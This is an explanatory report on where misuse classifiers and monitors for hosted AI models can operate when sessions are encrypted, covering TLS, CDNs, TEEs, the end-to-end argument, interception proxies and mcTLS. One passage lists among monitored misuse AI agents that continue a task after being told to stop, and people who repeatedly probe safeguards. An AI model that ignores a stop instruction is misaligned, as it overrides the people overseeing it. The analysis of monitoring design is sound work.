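# Where safety classifiers can run when sessions with hosted AI models are encrypted

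## How a session with a hosted model travels, and where it can be read

A hosted AI model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, runs on computers that its provider owns or rents, and people reach it over the internet through an app, a web page or their own software. The provider is the organisation that runs the model and answers requests to it. Organisations that buy access, often for many users of their own, are its customers. Providers use two kinds of system to try to catch people who use their models to break into computers, plan violence or produce images of child abuse. A safety classifier, usually itself a machine-learning model, labels a prompt, a response or a whole conversation as allowed or as a kind of misuse. A monitor tracks use over time and raises alerts, whether or not it can block anything.

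A hosted model and a safety classifier both need to read what users send and receive. Encryption turns readable content, called plaintext, into ciphertext that only the holder of a key can turn back. In *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) point out that, by the formal definition of secure encryption, an AI assistant given only ciphertext could not give a useful answer. An ordinary classifier, likewise, can work only where plaintext exists.

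### The path of a prompt

Suppose an engineer at a hospital asks a model about a flaw in the hospital's remote-access software. Documents from OpenAI and one of its suppliers show most of the route the question takes.

The session starts as plaintext on the engineer's device, where the app, the operating system and any program with permission to access the screen or keyboard can read it. It may also stay there. The ChatGPT desktop app keeps conversations on the user's computer by default, according to Fortune (2026).

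The app then opens a connection with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" in a web address. The server that answers proves its identity with a certificate, and the two sides agree on new keys and encrypt everything they then send each other. OpenAI uses TLS 1.2 or higher, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. The hospital's Wi-Fi operator and the internet carrier can see the server's address and the size and timing of the traffic, but normally not the text.

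The server that answers a request often belongs to a company other than the provider. Many large services sit behind a content-delivery network, a company with data centres around the world that receives requests close to the user, filters out attacks and passes on the rest. OpenAI names Cloudflare in this role in its June 2026 list of outside firms that handle customer data, for the API (the interface through which other software calls the model) and for the business versions of ChatGPT. Cloudflare's *Encryption modes* describes two separate connections, one from the visitor to Cloudflare and another from Cloudflare to the website's own server. The second is encrypted too, unless the website's owner picks another mode, but the request is plaintext at Cloudflare, between the two connections. Cloudflare's *Default HTTP Privacy* says that Cloudflare first drops some requests based on their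 address alone, then decrypts the others, applies the website's chosen rules, looks for a stored copy of the answer, and forwards what remains. Cloudflare states that this happens in memory, that machines do the inspection so that people don't have to see the content, and that only content eligible for caching is written to disk.

OpenAI confirms in its API documentation that Cloudflare decrypts requests sent to OpenAI's regional addresses in the United States and Europe, and does so inside the chosen region. On that route, the first machine after the engineer's own to hold the question in readable form belongs to Cloudflare, not to the hospital or OpenAI.

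The API server then checks the account and turns the text into tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for short strings of characters. This doesn't conceal the text, since anyone with the model's vocabulary table can turn the tokens back into words. OpenAI's software reads the question here, and any staff member with enough access to the server can read it too.

The tokens go to an accelerator, a graphics processor (GPU) or similar chip that runs the model, and must be unencrypted for the chip to compute with them. As it works, the chip stores intermediate results derived from the prompt, called key and value tensors, so that it doesn't have to recompute the earlier part of the conversation for each new token. According to OpenAI's documentation, encrypted copies of these tensors may stay on the GPU machines for up to 24 hours. Many of the machines belong to other companies. OpenAI lists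 Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras as cloud infrastructure providers. Anyone with full control of such a machine could in principle read its memory, unless special hardware prevents it.

The answer returns by the same route, a few tokens at a time, and is plaintext again at the API server, at Cloudflare and on the engineer's screen. If the model calls an outside tool, part of the conversation also goes to the tool's operator, and OpenAI warns that the operator applies its own retention rules.

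By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may hold prompts, responses and the classifiers' outputs. Some features also store "application state", such as a saved conversation. OpenAI's authorised staff, a few contractors and, where the law compels it, courts can read this stored data. The engineer's employer may also have access, since OpenAI offers Enterprise and Edu customers a compliance platform for retrieving logs of their ChatGPT workspace.

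### Four kinds of encryption

Companies use the word "encrypted" for arrangements that shut out very different people.

| Kind | Who holds the keys | Whom it shuts out | Who still reads the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| In transit (TLS) | The device and the server that answers it | Wi-Fi operators and internet carriers | The content-delivery network and the provider |
| At rest | Usually the provider, sometimes the customer | A thief who takes the disk | Any service or person with permission to use the key |
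| End-to-end, between people | The devices of sender and recipient | The messaging platform and everyone else in between | Sender and recipient |
| To a program on the provider's machine | A program inside protected hardware | The provider's staff and the machine's operator, if the hardware holds | The program, and anyone to whom it passes content |

Encryption at rest gives limited protection when the provider holds the key, because the provider can decrypt its disks if a judge orders it to. In its copyright suit against OpenAI, the New York Times demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations. An earlier order in the dispute had forced OpenAI to keep consumer ChatGPT and API content that it would otherwise have deleted on schedule. Customer-held keys add protection only if the provider cannot use them at will.

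End-to-end encryption between people is much stricter. Knodel and colleagues describe a sender, a recipient and a platform that carries the message but cannot decrypt it. Nobody outside the conversation may learn anything about the message. Formally, an observer who knows only the message's length cannot guess any function of its content, such as its first letter or whether it contains a given word, noticeably better than by chance. A safety verdict is also a function of the content, so revealing a label such as "cyber misuse, severe" to anyone outside the conversation breaches this standard, even if nothing else is revealed.

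In the newest arrangement, shown in the last row of the table, the user's device encrypts the prompt so that only a program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) can decrypt it. A TEE is an area of a computer whose memory the machine's operator should not be able to read. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that Apple, Google and Meta all run versions of this arrangement. It also says that the arrangement does not provide the guarantee of end-to-end encryption, because users still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse monitoring, among others.

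### The provider as an endpoint

The messaging sense of "end-to-end" does not apply unchanged to hosted models, because a hosted model has to read a prompt to answer it, while a messaging platform can deliver messages without reading them.

*Definition of End-to-end Encryption* (Knodel, 2023), a since-expired working draft for the internet's main standards body, defines an "end" as whatever sends or receives messages, and treats confidentiality as broken if content can be decrypted anywhere between the ends. The definition is plainly meant for people. Its examples of an end are a user, a device beside the user, or a set of devices that the user controls, and the draft requires the application to work for the end user and nobody else. A company's data centre does not fit this description well. Read literally, however, the definition would count a chatbot as an end, so an encrypted connection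 from the engineer's laptop to OpenAI's servers would satisfy it even though OpenAI could read every word.

At a dinner with reporters in August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "very serious" about encrypting ChatGPT but gave no timeline. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* reported that temporary chats would probably come first. These were the easy case because they stay out of the user's history and out of training, although OpenAI could keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety, and a court order from that May was requiring it to keep them anyway. Axios noted that OpenAI would be a party to the conversation, so even with encryption in transit it would still have text that it could hand to the police. The rest of ChatGPT is harder to encrypt because features such as long-term memory need continuing access to user data. Altman's own concern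 was largely legal, as he wanted medical or legal questions put to an AI to have the same protection as those put to a doctor or a lawyer.

OpenAI described a firmer plan in November 2025, in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, wrote that the long-term roadmap included "client-side encryption for your messages with ChatGPT", which would keep conversations inaccessible to anyone else, "even OpenAI". In the same paragraph he promised fully automated systems to detect safety issues, and said that only serious misuse and critical risks, such as a threat to someone's life, might reach a small, vetted team of human reviewers.

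These promises are in tension because they require a detector with access to plaintext, a company without that access, and some way to pass selected plaintext from the detector to the company. Stuckey did not say where the detector would run or who would hold the key that decrypts a conversation for a reviewer. Client-side encryption doesn't answer either question, because the model must still decrypt the prompt somewhere.

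OpenAI has since advertised a job, *Software Engineer, Private Computing*, on a team that builds TEEs and end-to-end encryption into ChatGPT, the API and future consumer devices. The duties include integration with the safety infrastructure. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads a related team there, argues in the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, that such technology can support strong safeguards without routine human access. He names trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates as challenges. The "locked chats" that ChatGPT users received in October 2026 only hide a conversation behind a four-digit PIN. Engadget's *ChatGPT now lets you lock sensitive chats behind a PIN* notes that they are not end-to-end encrypted and do not change how long OpenAI keeps the text. According to OpenAI, the employer's compliance logs still include locked chats in business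 workspaces.

A chatbot can also weaken the protection that encryption gives messages between people. Fortune reported on a plug-in that brings content from Apple's Messages app into ChatGPT. If the user stores the conversation in the cloud, the messages fall under ChatGPT's retention rules, which a critic quoted in the article called a "side door" around the encryption. The encryption itself still works. Knodel and colleagues compare this to a friend who decodes a coded letter and shows it to someone else, except that software can share the message without anyone deciding to.

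### The four jobs of a safety system

Input screening happens after the prompt arrives and before the model answers. Refusing a request then takes little compute, and the model has not yet written anything harmful. But the screen covers only the request, and the engineer's question about the remote-access flaw would look much the same whether a defender or an intruder sent it. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. The API also scans images and files for child sexual abuse material on submission. OpenAI keeps a suspect image for manual review even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement under which the provider otherwise keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request.

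Screening the output is harder to time because the app shows the model's answer token by token as it is produced. A classifier that waits for the whole answer makes the user wait too. If it judges fragments instead, it may pass the first half of a dangerous procedure before the purpose is clear, and it cannot retract text that has already reached the user. A provider can hold back a short run of tokens until the classifier has passed them, which adds a small delay. With any of these approaches, the classifier has to run either between the accelerator and the point where the reply is encrypted, or on the user's device after decryption.

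Some misuse is visible only in a review of many sessions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example that Aleah Houze, head of product policy at OpenAI, gave reporters. In it, a person asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question has innocent uses. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, groups that coordinate across accounts, and AI agents that continue a task after being told to stop. A classifier that examines one exchange at a time and keeps no record will miss most of this misuse.

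Human reviewers handle the cases that the programs cannot settle. OpenAI gives some of this work to contractors. It lists TaskUs and Accenture as moderators of content from the API and ChatGPT Business, and says they see only samples of what its models have flagged. Encryption disrupts human review more than the other three jobs, because encryption that shuts staff out is meant to stop them from reading sessions.

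### Six questions for every placement

When encryption makes a session unreadable along part of its route, these jobs have to be done where plaintext is still available, or without plaintext. The candidate positions can be compared on six questions. The benchmark is a classifier on the provider's own API server with no encryption beyond TLS, which does well on the first five questions and badly on the last.

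1. Does it see plaintext? The benchmark sees all of it. A position may also offer only a part, such as the prompt without the reply, or only traces like size and timing.

2. Can it block? A classifier in the path of the request can stop an answer before the user has it. One that reads a copy afterwards can raise an alert or close an account, which is little use if a single answer was all the person wanted.

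3. Who can tamper with it? On the provider's server, only the provider and whoever breaks in. On a user's own device the list includes the user, who is the person under suspicion.

4. Can it remember across sessions? This takes stored content, or at least stored verdicts, and a way to tell that two requests came from the same person. Knodel and colleagues count unlinkability, which denies exactly that knowledge, among the properties that people have come to expect of encrypted messengers. A system that offers it to users gives up part of the third job.

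5. Can the provider update it quickly? When a new way around the safeguards starts to spread, the provider can change a classifier on its own server the same day. Any design that lets outsiders verify which software is running has to let them verify the new version as well.

6. What does it reveal, and to whom? The benchmark reveals everything to the provider. The alternatives try to let out only a safety signal, for instance a category and a severity. A signal with ten categories and three severities, plus the case of no alert, has 31 possible values and so carries less than five bits of information per exchange. That is very little next to a conversation, but the number of bits says nothing about which bits they are. Whoever writes the classifier decides that, and a classifier rewritten to flag any mention of a trade union would need only one.

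## The end-to-end argument and what it says about safety checks

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) gives a rule for deciding which checks belong in a network and which belong in the computers attached to it. The rule became a core design principle of the internet. "End-to-end" has a broader meaning in the paper than in "end-to-end encryption". It covers any function that a designer could put in more than one place, and encryption is only one of the paper's examples.

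### The premises

The argument divides a system into a communication network and the applications that use it. A designer can build a function, such as catching errors or suppressing duplicate messages, into the network, the applications, or both.

The end-to-end argument starts from the premise that some functions can be "completely and correctly" implemented only with the knowledge and help of the applications at the endpoints, because only those applications define what counts as success. If so, the applications have to perform the function themselves, however well the network performs its own version. The network's version is unnecessary for correctness but may still save time, so whether to include it is an engineering tradeoff.

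A further premise is that a function built into a network burdens every application on it, including those that don't need the function. The network also tends to have less information than the applications, so it may perform the function less efficiently. Saltzer and colleagues call the end-to-end argument a guideline, not an absolute rule.

### A file transfer with numbers

The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is copying a file from one computer's disk to another's. The connection can damage the file, but so can a disk read error, a bug in the copying software or a brief memory fault.

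Suppose the file passes through five machines, including the sender and the receiver, and each machine silently corrupts one file in 10,000 in its own memory. Every link between them uses a checksum, a short number computed from the data, so that the next machine can detect damage on the wire and ask for a fresh copy. Even if these link checks work perfectly, they miss the memory faults, because a machine that has corrupted a file computes the outgoing checksum from the corrupted version, so the two match when the next machine checks them. The chance that a file survives all five machines is 0.9999 to the fifth power, or about 0.9995, so about 5 files in 10,000 arrive corrupted after passing every link check.

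Saltzer and colleagues propose a check at the ends instead. The receiver reads the copy back from its disk, computes a checksum and sends it to the sender, which compares it with the original's checksum and starts again if the two differ. A 32-bit checksum catches all but about one in four billion corrupted files, and the sender repeats only one transfer in 2,000. Making all five machines ten times more reliable would cut failures to one transfer in 20,000, but a careful user would still need the final check.

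Something close to this happened on a network at MIT. It used a checksum on each hop between gateways, the machines that join networks together, and programmers assumed this made delivery reliable. But one gateway had a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied. People repeatedly sent the source files of an operating system through it, and the owners of the damaged files ended up comparing them by hand with old listings.

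Checks inside the network can still be very useful. Saltzer and colleagues also consider a network that loses one message in a hundred. If the sender checks only at the end and resends the whole file after any loss, a file of 100 messages arrives whole in about 37 attempts out of 100, and a file of 1,000 messages in only about one attempt in 23,000. Resending just the lost messages avoids this problem and adds about one per cent to the traffic. Either the network or the application can do it.

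### When one end is the adversary

Misuse detection fits the premise about knowledge well. A middlebox, a device or service on the network path that inspects or changes traffic, might decrypt the hospital engineer's question about a flaw in remote-access software. But it would have no record of what the engineer asked last week from home or, if it inspects only prompts, of whether the model refused. The provider can know both, although it may not know whether the hospital authorised the work.

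Saltzer and colleagues describe a similar gap with delivery receipts. The ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, returned a receipt to the sender for every message it delivered. These receipts were of little use to applications, which needed confirmation that the receiving computer had acted on the message.

Misuse detection differs from file transfer in whether both ends will help with the check. In a file transfer, both ends want an accurate copy, but a person who wants a model to write malware doesn't want to help a classifier detect it. *The End-to-End Argument and Application Design* (Clark and Blumenthal, 2011) examines how trust affects where functions are placed. It points out that even the file-transfer check depends on honest ends, since a computer could deliberately corrupt a file and report the checksum of the correct version. Client-side scanning, which checks content on the user's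 own device, has the same weakness if the user can alter the program that reports the verdict.

In their 1984 paper, Saltzer and colleagues argue that applications should do their own encryption, because a network that encrypts for them has to hold the keys and delivers the data unencrypted at the far end. But they allow that a network might also encrypt all its traffic automatically, to guard against a user or program that deliberately sends out information it should not expose. The endpoints cannot be relied on for this safeguard, because the user or program there may be the one leaking the information. The paper treats this as a separate requirement from protecting an application's data, and says that neither form of encryption can fully meet both.

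Distrust between users had become common by 2001, when Blumenthal and Clark published *Rethinking the design of the Internet*. The paper covers cases where one end is dishonest or unwilling, including spam, hostile software and cheating in online games. Players cheat by modifying the game on their own computers. The designers can either add cheat detection to every player's machine or route the play through a server and check it there.

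Blumenthal and Clark accept that some users will evade a check that runs on their own machines, and ask how much that matters. For example, browsers could record taxable purchases. Some people would use altered browsers, but a government could estimate the lost revenue and decide whether it was tolerable. Eavesdropping on suspected terrorists is different, because nobody can compel them to use software that allows it, and they may encrypt the one conversation the police want to hear. The same distinction applies to misuse of AI models. A check that skilled users can defeat may still prevent much casual misuse, but it gives little protection where a single success could do great harm.

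"Rethinking the Design of the Internet" also discusses labels as a compromise between hiding a message and exposing it. California law required unsolicited email advertising to carry "ADV:" at the start of the subject line, so a filter could identify it without reading the rest of the message. Labels work only if someone attaches them honestly and someone else can punish false ones. A safety signal is also a label, which a classifier attaches because senders can't be expected to report their own misuse.

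### Placing functions where trust lies

Ten years later, Clark and Blumenthal rewrote the central premise. In their version, a function needs the knowledge and help of an application standing "at a point where it can be trusted to do its job". They call this the "trust-to-trust" argument.

Clark and Blumenthal's version of the end-to-end argument accounts for some sensible practices that a literal reading of the older version would discourage. For example, many people let a mail company check their messages for viruses before delivery. The company can compare mail going to many recipients, and can stop a virus before it reaches a computer with a flaw the owner cannot repair. If the recipient has chosen the company, they count its server as part of the recipient's own end, wherever it is on the network.

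Clark and Blumenthal would like end users to make these decisions about trust. Misuse detection is hard to reconcile with this preference, because a person planning misuse would choose to have no check, and many innocent users might do the same. Clark and Blumenthal recognise that people have to accept some services, such as an employer's mail server, and call this mandatory delegation. In their view, a service is not untrustworthy just because people have to use it. Some employees are comfortable with how their employer runs its systems, while others fear surveillance.

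However, trust depends on who is judging. Clark and Blumenthal observe that "sometimes one actor's end is another actor's middle". The provider of a hosted model trusts a classifier on its own server, while a user worried about privacy may trust only a program on their own laptop. The trust-to-trust argument gives no basis for choosing between them, so although it is more realistic than the original argument, it can be used to settle fewer cases.

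Clark and Blumenthal suggest that parties who distrust each other use a third party that both trust, as when a credit-card company stands behind a sale between strangers. A published classifier running in a TEE can be seen as an attempt to build such a third party out of hardware and software. Its success depends on whether both sides have good reason to trust the hardware and the people who update the software.

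The Internet Architecture Board, which advises the internet's main standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), considered services of this kind in 2002, after a group proposed a common design for letting intermediate servers process traffic on behalf of users or websites. Clark and Blumenthal report that the board would accept such a service only if one of the ends had explicitly put it in place and messages were openly addressed to it. The board also wanted the people responsible for the ends to be able to detect inappropriate behaviour by the service. Clark and Blumenthal doubt that this helps most people, who cannot verify what a program does even on their own machine.

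### The dispute over checks in the path

Disputes about middleboxes often mix the technical idea that the edge must do whatever the middle cannot do well with a moral preference for endpoints over networks. A set of slides from Cisco (2001) separates the two. *Future of End-to-End* (Kempf and Austein, 2004) similarly describes how a principle about where not to put functions came to stand for openness, user choice and the easy development of new services.

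The main practical advantage of a check in the path is that one device can cover many users. A firewall on a company's internet link protects every computer behind it, including those that nobody keeps up to date. Blumenthal and Clark note that most users reach the internet over a single connection, which is an obvious place to put the device. If the traffic is strongly encrypted, however, the device can read little more than addresses and a few other control fields, so it can do little except block the whole exchange. Some organisations get round this with interception proxies, which can decrypt traffic because the organisation has configured its computers to trust them.

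For a hosted model, the provider's server covers many users better than a device on the customer's network does, because it receives every request to the model, including those an engineer sends from a phone over a mobile network. A customer has a stronger case for its own device if its staff use chatbots from ten companies, since no single provider receives all their requests.

Unreliable endpoints are another reason to put checks in the path. Spyware can make a computer act against its owner's interests, and Clark and Blumenthal consider the loss of trust in one's own machine a worse problem for the end-to-end argument than the spread of services in the network. But the operator in the middle may be unreliable too. Clark and Blumenthal describe a volunteer in Africa who had to use a mail server that often lost messages. Users there began to number their emails in the subject line and confirm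 receipt by hand, because they could not realistically switch servers.

RFC 8404, a 2018 IETF document, collects network operators' practices that widespread encryption disrupts, including ways of managing traffic and dealing with attacks. Clark and Blumenthal agree that some protection has to be inside the network, since two endpoints that trust each other cannot by themselves stop a flood of hostile traffic. But stopping a flood mostly requires information about addresses and traffic volumes, which TLS leaves visible, so it is a poor reason to read prompts.

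Critics of checks in the path object first that they create new targets. An intruder who breaks into a decrypting middlebox can read the traffic of everyone behind it. Defenders can reply that the provider's server concentrates plaintext in the same way, and that a professional security team may guard a middlebox better than employees guard their laptops. This reply is fair if the middlebox replaces a risk at one of the ends, but usually it adds a third place to attack, because the laptop and the provider's server still hold the plaintext.

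Middleboxes can also make it harder to change the applications whose traffic they handle, an effect that engineers call ossification. Blumenthal and Clark give the example of network address translation, in which a device rewrites the addresses on passing packets. Some applications also carry an address inside their messages, so the device must be programmed to handle each of them, and a new application may fail until someone updates the device. A prompt filter would likewise need an update whenever a provider changed its message format. The harm is smaller if the filter serves only one application. Blumenthal and Clark distinguish equipment "in" the network, whose failure can affect everyone, from services attached to it, which affect only the applications that use them.

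Surveillance is the objection with the most political weight. In 2000, the IETF declined to design protocols for wiretapping. In RFC 7258 (2014), it called pervasive monitoring an attack, whatever the motive, and said protocol designers should counter it where possible. The Internet Architecture Board added in RFC 8890 (2020) that the IETF should favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties.

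Defenders of inspection reply that some users are dangerous. Clark and Blumenthal take this seriously, and write that a network without controls empowers "good guys" and "bad guys" alike. Blumenthal and Clark suggest that most people raised with free speech will side with "dissidents" against a "repressive" government that wants to wiretap them, but that many become less certain if the dissidents are called terrorists. A network device cannot reliably tell the two apart, and one built to wiretap terrorists would also work on dissidents. This is a good reason to keep general inspection out of the network. It applies less to a provider that checks messages addressed to itself, because the provider is not reading other people's mail.

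### AI inside encrypted applications

Knodel and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether an AI model can process content that people exchange under end-to-end encryption, for instance to summarise a group chat, without breaking the guarantees of that encryption.

"How to Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI" concludes that running a model on the user's own device is fully compatible with end-to-end encryption, since no outside server handles the messages, but such devices can run only small models. Processing plaintext on a company's server is not compatible. Fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, could in principle be compatible, but it is far too slow for running AI models.

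Knodel and colleagues are more sceptical of TEEs. Encryption depends on mathematical problems that specialists have tried to solve for decades, while a TEE depends on the design and manufacture of a chip. Researchers keep finding flaws in such chips, and some of these flaws can't be fully repaired by any known technique. The paper therefore says that the two kinds of security are not interchangeable, even where they have similar goals.

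Knodel and colleagues set two conditions for a company that processes encrypted messages on its servers. No third party should be able to see or use the content, or anything derived from it, without breaking the encryption, and the company may use a person's content only to fulfil that person's requests. Read strictly, the second condition rules out many safety checks, because a user who asks for a summary has not asked to be checked for misuse. They also want processing to be stateless, carrying nothing over from one request to the next, which would exclude a monitor that stores its earlier verdicts.

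According to the paper, no major encrypted application meets the strictest standard. The messaging app Signal, for example, can show a preview of a linked web page, which discloses a little content to an outside party. Knodel and colleagues tolerate such "caveat features" if the disclosure is strictly limited and each user can switch the feature off. A small safety signal might meet the first condition, but one that met the second would be nearly useless, because a suspect could switch it off.

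Most use of a hosted model falls outside these restrictions. In an example from Knodel and colleagues, Alice asks a cloud-based assistant called Hal about the weather. Neither Hal nor the company behind it is a third party to her question, because she put it to them. By the same definition, if she pastes in a private message from Bob, the company is a third party to that message. Knodel and colleagues also exclude standalone chatbots from their analysis, unless the provider gives the impression that the chatbot is end-to-end encrypted. OpenAI's plan for client-side encryption comes close to giving that impression.

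Companies have since answered some of the paper's factual questions. When Knodel and colleagues revised it in March 2025, they could not establish whether Meta used trusted hardware for its AI assistant in WhatsApp. Meta now runs some AI processing in TEEs, according to the LessWrong essay on private AI clouds. This does not address their objection that TEEs and encryption rest on different assumptions, an objection that would apply even to a well-built TEE.

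### The provider as an end with its own reasons to check

For a hosted model, the end-to-end argument favours a classifier at the provider's end, although the argument is often used against inspection. The provider takes part in the exchange and has its own reasons to prevent misuse. It can see the prompt and the reply together, which is most of what the check needs, and it does not depend on the user's help. Blumenthal and Clark write that when one side of a two-party exchange seems malicious, the first defence is for the other side to end it. A provider does this when it refuses a request or closes an account. A filter in the path can save work by removing obvious cases early, just as resending lost messages saves work in a file transfer, but it cannot replace the check at the provider's end.

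The end-to-end argument is less helpful for deciding which part of the provider should count as the end. Without a TEE, the company and its software are in practice one party. A TEE separates them, so only the program inside can read the plaintext, even though the company outside has the reason to check it. The argument doesn't determine how much the program should pass to the company.

The end-to-end argument also gives no guidance on how long to keep records. Once the checksums match, the two computers in a file transfer no longer need a record of the transfer, but a provider looking for misuse across sessions may still need its records.

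Customers such as the hospital, which is between the engineer and the provider, also make it harder to say which parties are the ends. The provider may regard the hospital as the end because its contract is with the hospital, but to the engineer the hospital is an intermediary that comes with the job. Both the hospital and the provider have reasons to check what the engineer does, and they can reach different verdicts on the same conversation. For example, the provider may mistake a test break-in that the hospital ordered for a real attack.

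## Checks in the network between user and provider

The hospital can check the engineer's ChatGPT prompts on its own network by using an interception proxy, which poses as the ChatGPT website to the engineer's computer and as the engineer's computer to the website.

### How an interception proxy reads TLS traffic

1. The hospital's administrators install a root certificate on every work computer. A root certificate identifies an authority whose signature the computer accepts as proof of a website's identity, and this one belongs to the hospital's proxy.
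2. The engineer opens ChatGPT in a browser. The proxy answers in place of the real server, with a certificate for ChatGPT's address that it has just generated and signed itself.
3. The browser finds the signer among its trusted authorities and sets up an encrypted connection, which ends at the proxy.
4. The proxy opens a second encrypted connection, this time to the real server.
5. The prompt arrives over the first connection. The proxy decrypts it, applies the hospital's rules to the plaintext and encrypts it again for the second connection. The reply takes the same route back.

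The browser shows its usual padlock, so the engineer is unlikely to notice the proxy without examining the certificate. An app that carries its own list of acceptable keys can refuse the proxy's certificate, and the connection then fails.

In *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017) found a way to count such proxies from the website's side. Each browser opens a TLS connection with a characteristic list of the encryption methods and extra features it supports. A proxy sends its own list but usually passes on the browser's name, so the list often doesn't match the named browser. For example, no major browser had ever supported an extension called Heartbeat, yet 82% of the intercepted connections offered it.

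The researchers applied this test to 7.75 billion connections in 2015 and 2016. They found interception on 4.0% of connections to Firefox's update servers, 6.2% of those to a group of shopping sites, and 10.9% of those to Cloudflare from large networks in the United States. Two earlier studies had found rates of 0.2% and 0.4%. The Cloudflare figure is the least certain, because connections from automated programs that give a false browser name look much like intercepted connections. Much of the interception took place on the user's own computer. Where the researchers could identify the product behind an intercepted shopping-site connection, it was antivirus software in 58% of cases and a corporate proxy in 35%.

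Interception often made the connection less secure. Durumeric and colleagues compared the encryption each browser would have used with what the proxy used instead. In their table of results, security fell for 66% of the intercepted Firefox connections, 27% of the shopping-site ones and 45% of the Cloudflare ones, although the paper's introduction gives 97%, 32% and 54%. Network middleboxes did worse than antivirus software. On the shopping sites, 62% of the connections through middleboxes became less secure, and 58% had flaws that could let an attacker intercept them too. Of twelve corporate products the researchers tested in their laboratory, eleven weakened connections with their default settings, and three did not check websites' certificates properly. If a hospital used one of those three to read its engineer's prompts, an attacker between the proxy and OpenAI could pose as OpenAI and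 read them too.

These figures describe the browsers and products of ten years ago and are a poor guide to present rates. The underlying weakness remains, because a browser can check only the connection it takes part in. The security of the second connection depends on who makes and configures the proxy.

### Limited access with both ends' consent

Naylor, Schomp and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-Context TLS (mcTLS)*, proposed a narrower and more open role for middleboxes. They objected that an ordinary proxy can read and change everything, that the server doesn't know the proxy is there, and that the client can't tell whether the proxy's connection to the server is encrypted.

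mcTLS divides a session into "contexts", each with its own keys. A web session might use four, for the headers and the body of the request and of the reply. The client and the server each generate half of every key, and each sends its halves only to the middleboxes it is willing to admit. One half is useless without the other, so a middlebox gets access only if both ends agree.

Reading and writing require different keys. Every record carries three authentication codes, which are short values that only the holder of the right key can compute. Everyone with read access holds the first key, devices with write access also hold the second, and only the client and server hold the third. If a read-only device alters a prompt, the server detects the tampering because the device lacks the second key and cannot compute a valid second code. If a device with write access alters the prompt, the second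 code is valid but the third no longer matches, so the server can determine that an authorised device made the change.

Under this scheme, the hospital's filter could read prompts but could not alter them or read the replies. OpenAI could refuse the filter by withholding its halves of the keys. Naylor and colleagues suggest that a bank should refuse filters this way to protect careless customers.

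Web pages loaded about as quickly with the scheme as with normal TLS once the researchers had switched off a setting that delays small packets, although the server could open 23% to 35% fewer new connections per second. A server can avoid most of this slowdown by letting the client generate and distribute the keys, but it then loses its veto over middleboxes.

mcTLS was nevertheless little used, and its need for cooperation is probably a large part of the reason. The browser, the server and the middlebox all need new software. If the server doesn't have it, the session falls back to ordinary TLS and the filter can read nothing, so a company would still need its root certificate. An interception proxy works today with any website and needs nobody else's permission. *And Then There Were More*, which proposes a later protocol called Middlebox TLS, lists support for older clients among the practical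 needs that existing designs had not met.

Proposals for safer interception also met opposition in principle. Durumeric and colleagues report that standards groups received them "with great hostility". Peled, Zevenbergen and Feamster examined the ethics of mcTLS in *The Man in the Middlebox*. Naylor and colleagues left open how a browser should explain to its user who can read what. They thought the familiar padlock would be misleading, and that nobody would want to set permissions for every website.

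Companies intercepted encrypted traffic despite the refusal to standardise the practice. *A Formal Treatment of Accountable Proxying over TLS* points out that improvised decryption turns a well-studied two-party protocol into a multi-party one with unknown security properties. Other researchers have tried to avoid decryption by letting a device search encrypted traffic for forbidden patterns or check a proof that the traffic follows the rules.

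### Company gateways and data-loss filters

A company can screen prompts to AI services by adding a data-loss filter to its interception proxy. The filter searches outgoing traffic for material the company doesn't want to release, such as patient records or source code. A company that writes its own software on top of a model can instead use an AI gateway, a server that receives all the software's model requests. A gateway needs no substitute certificate because the software connects to it directly. It reads each request, applies the company's rules and forwards the request to the provider, usually with an account key that employees never see.

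Both kinds of check can stop a prompt, remove a name from it or block a service entirely. They work best on information with a fixed format. A filter can find payment-card numbers, for example, by looking for 16 digits and testing whether the last one fits the other 15. A random 16-digit number passes this test one time in ten, so the filter will raise some false alarms, and it will miss a card number written out in words. A description of a patient who is recognisable but not named has no fixed format, so the filter needs a classifier to detect it.

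These checks serve the employer. The hospital mainly wants to keep patient records from leaving, which the provider may not regard as misuse at all, and it has little reason to tell OpenAI about the prompts it blocks. The provider cannot rely on its customers' filters to enforce its own rules, because a criminal who opens an account with a stolen card has no employer to screen the prompts, and a company that planned to misuse a model would leave its filter off.

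### Why a second layer of encryption blinds them

An interception proxy removes one layer of TLS. If the message inside has a second layer of encryption and the decryption key is on the model's server, the proxy gets only ciphertext.

*Application-Layer TLS* (Friel, Barnes and Pritikin, 2017), a draft that three Cisco engineers submitted to the IETF, describes how to use existing protocols to keep a session private from a proxy that decrypts web traffic. The client and the service run a complete TLS session inside the bodies of ordinary web messages. The proxy can open the outer connection and read the web messages, but the session inside them stays encrypted. This makes the proxy "untrusted transport", much like the Wi-Fi operator in an ordinary session.

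An app that encrypts prompts to a program inside a TEE has the same effect. The hospital can't use its root certificate to read the prompts, because a well-designed app checks the inner key by its own rules and ignores the computer's list of trusted authorities. The same encryption keeps a content-delivery network such as Cloudflare from reading them. The hospital can still see the server's address and the size and timing of the traffic, so it can allow or block the whole service, but it can no longer block individual prompts.

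An AI gateway can still check prompts if the company's software gives it the plaintext and the gateway adds the inner encryption itself, effectively acting as the client. This isn't possible with the provider's own app, which encrypts prompts on an employee's laptop before they reach any company server. A hospital that has to account for patient data might therefore block the app, and some staff would then use their phones instead.

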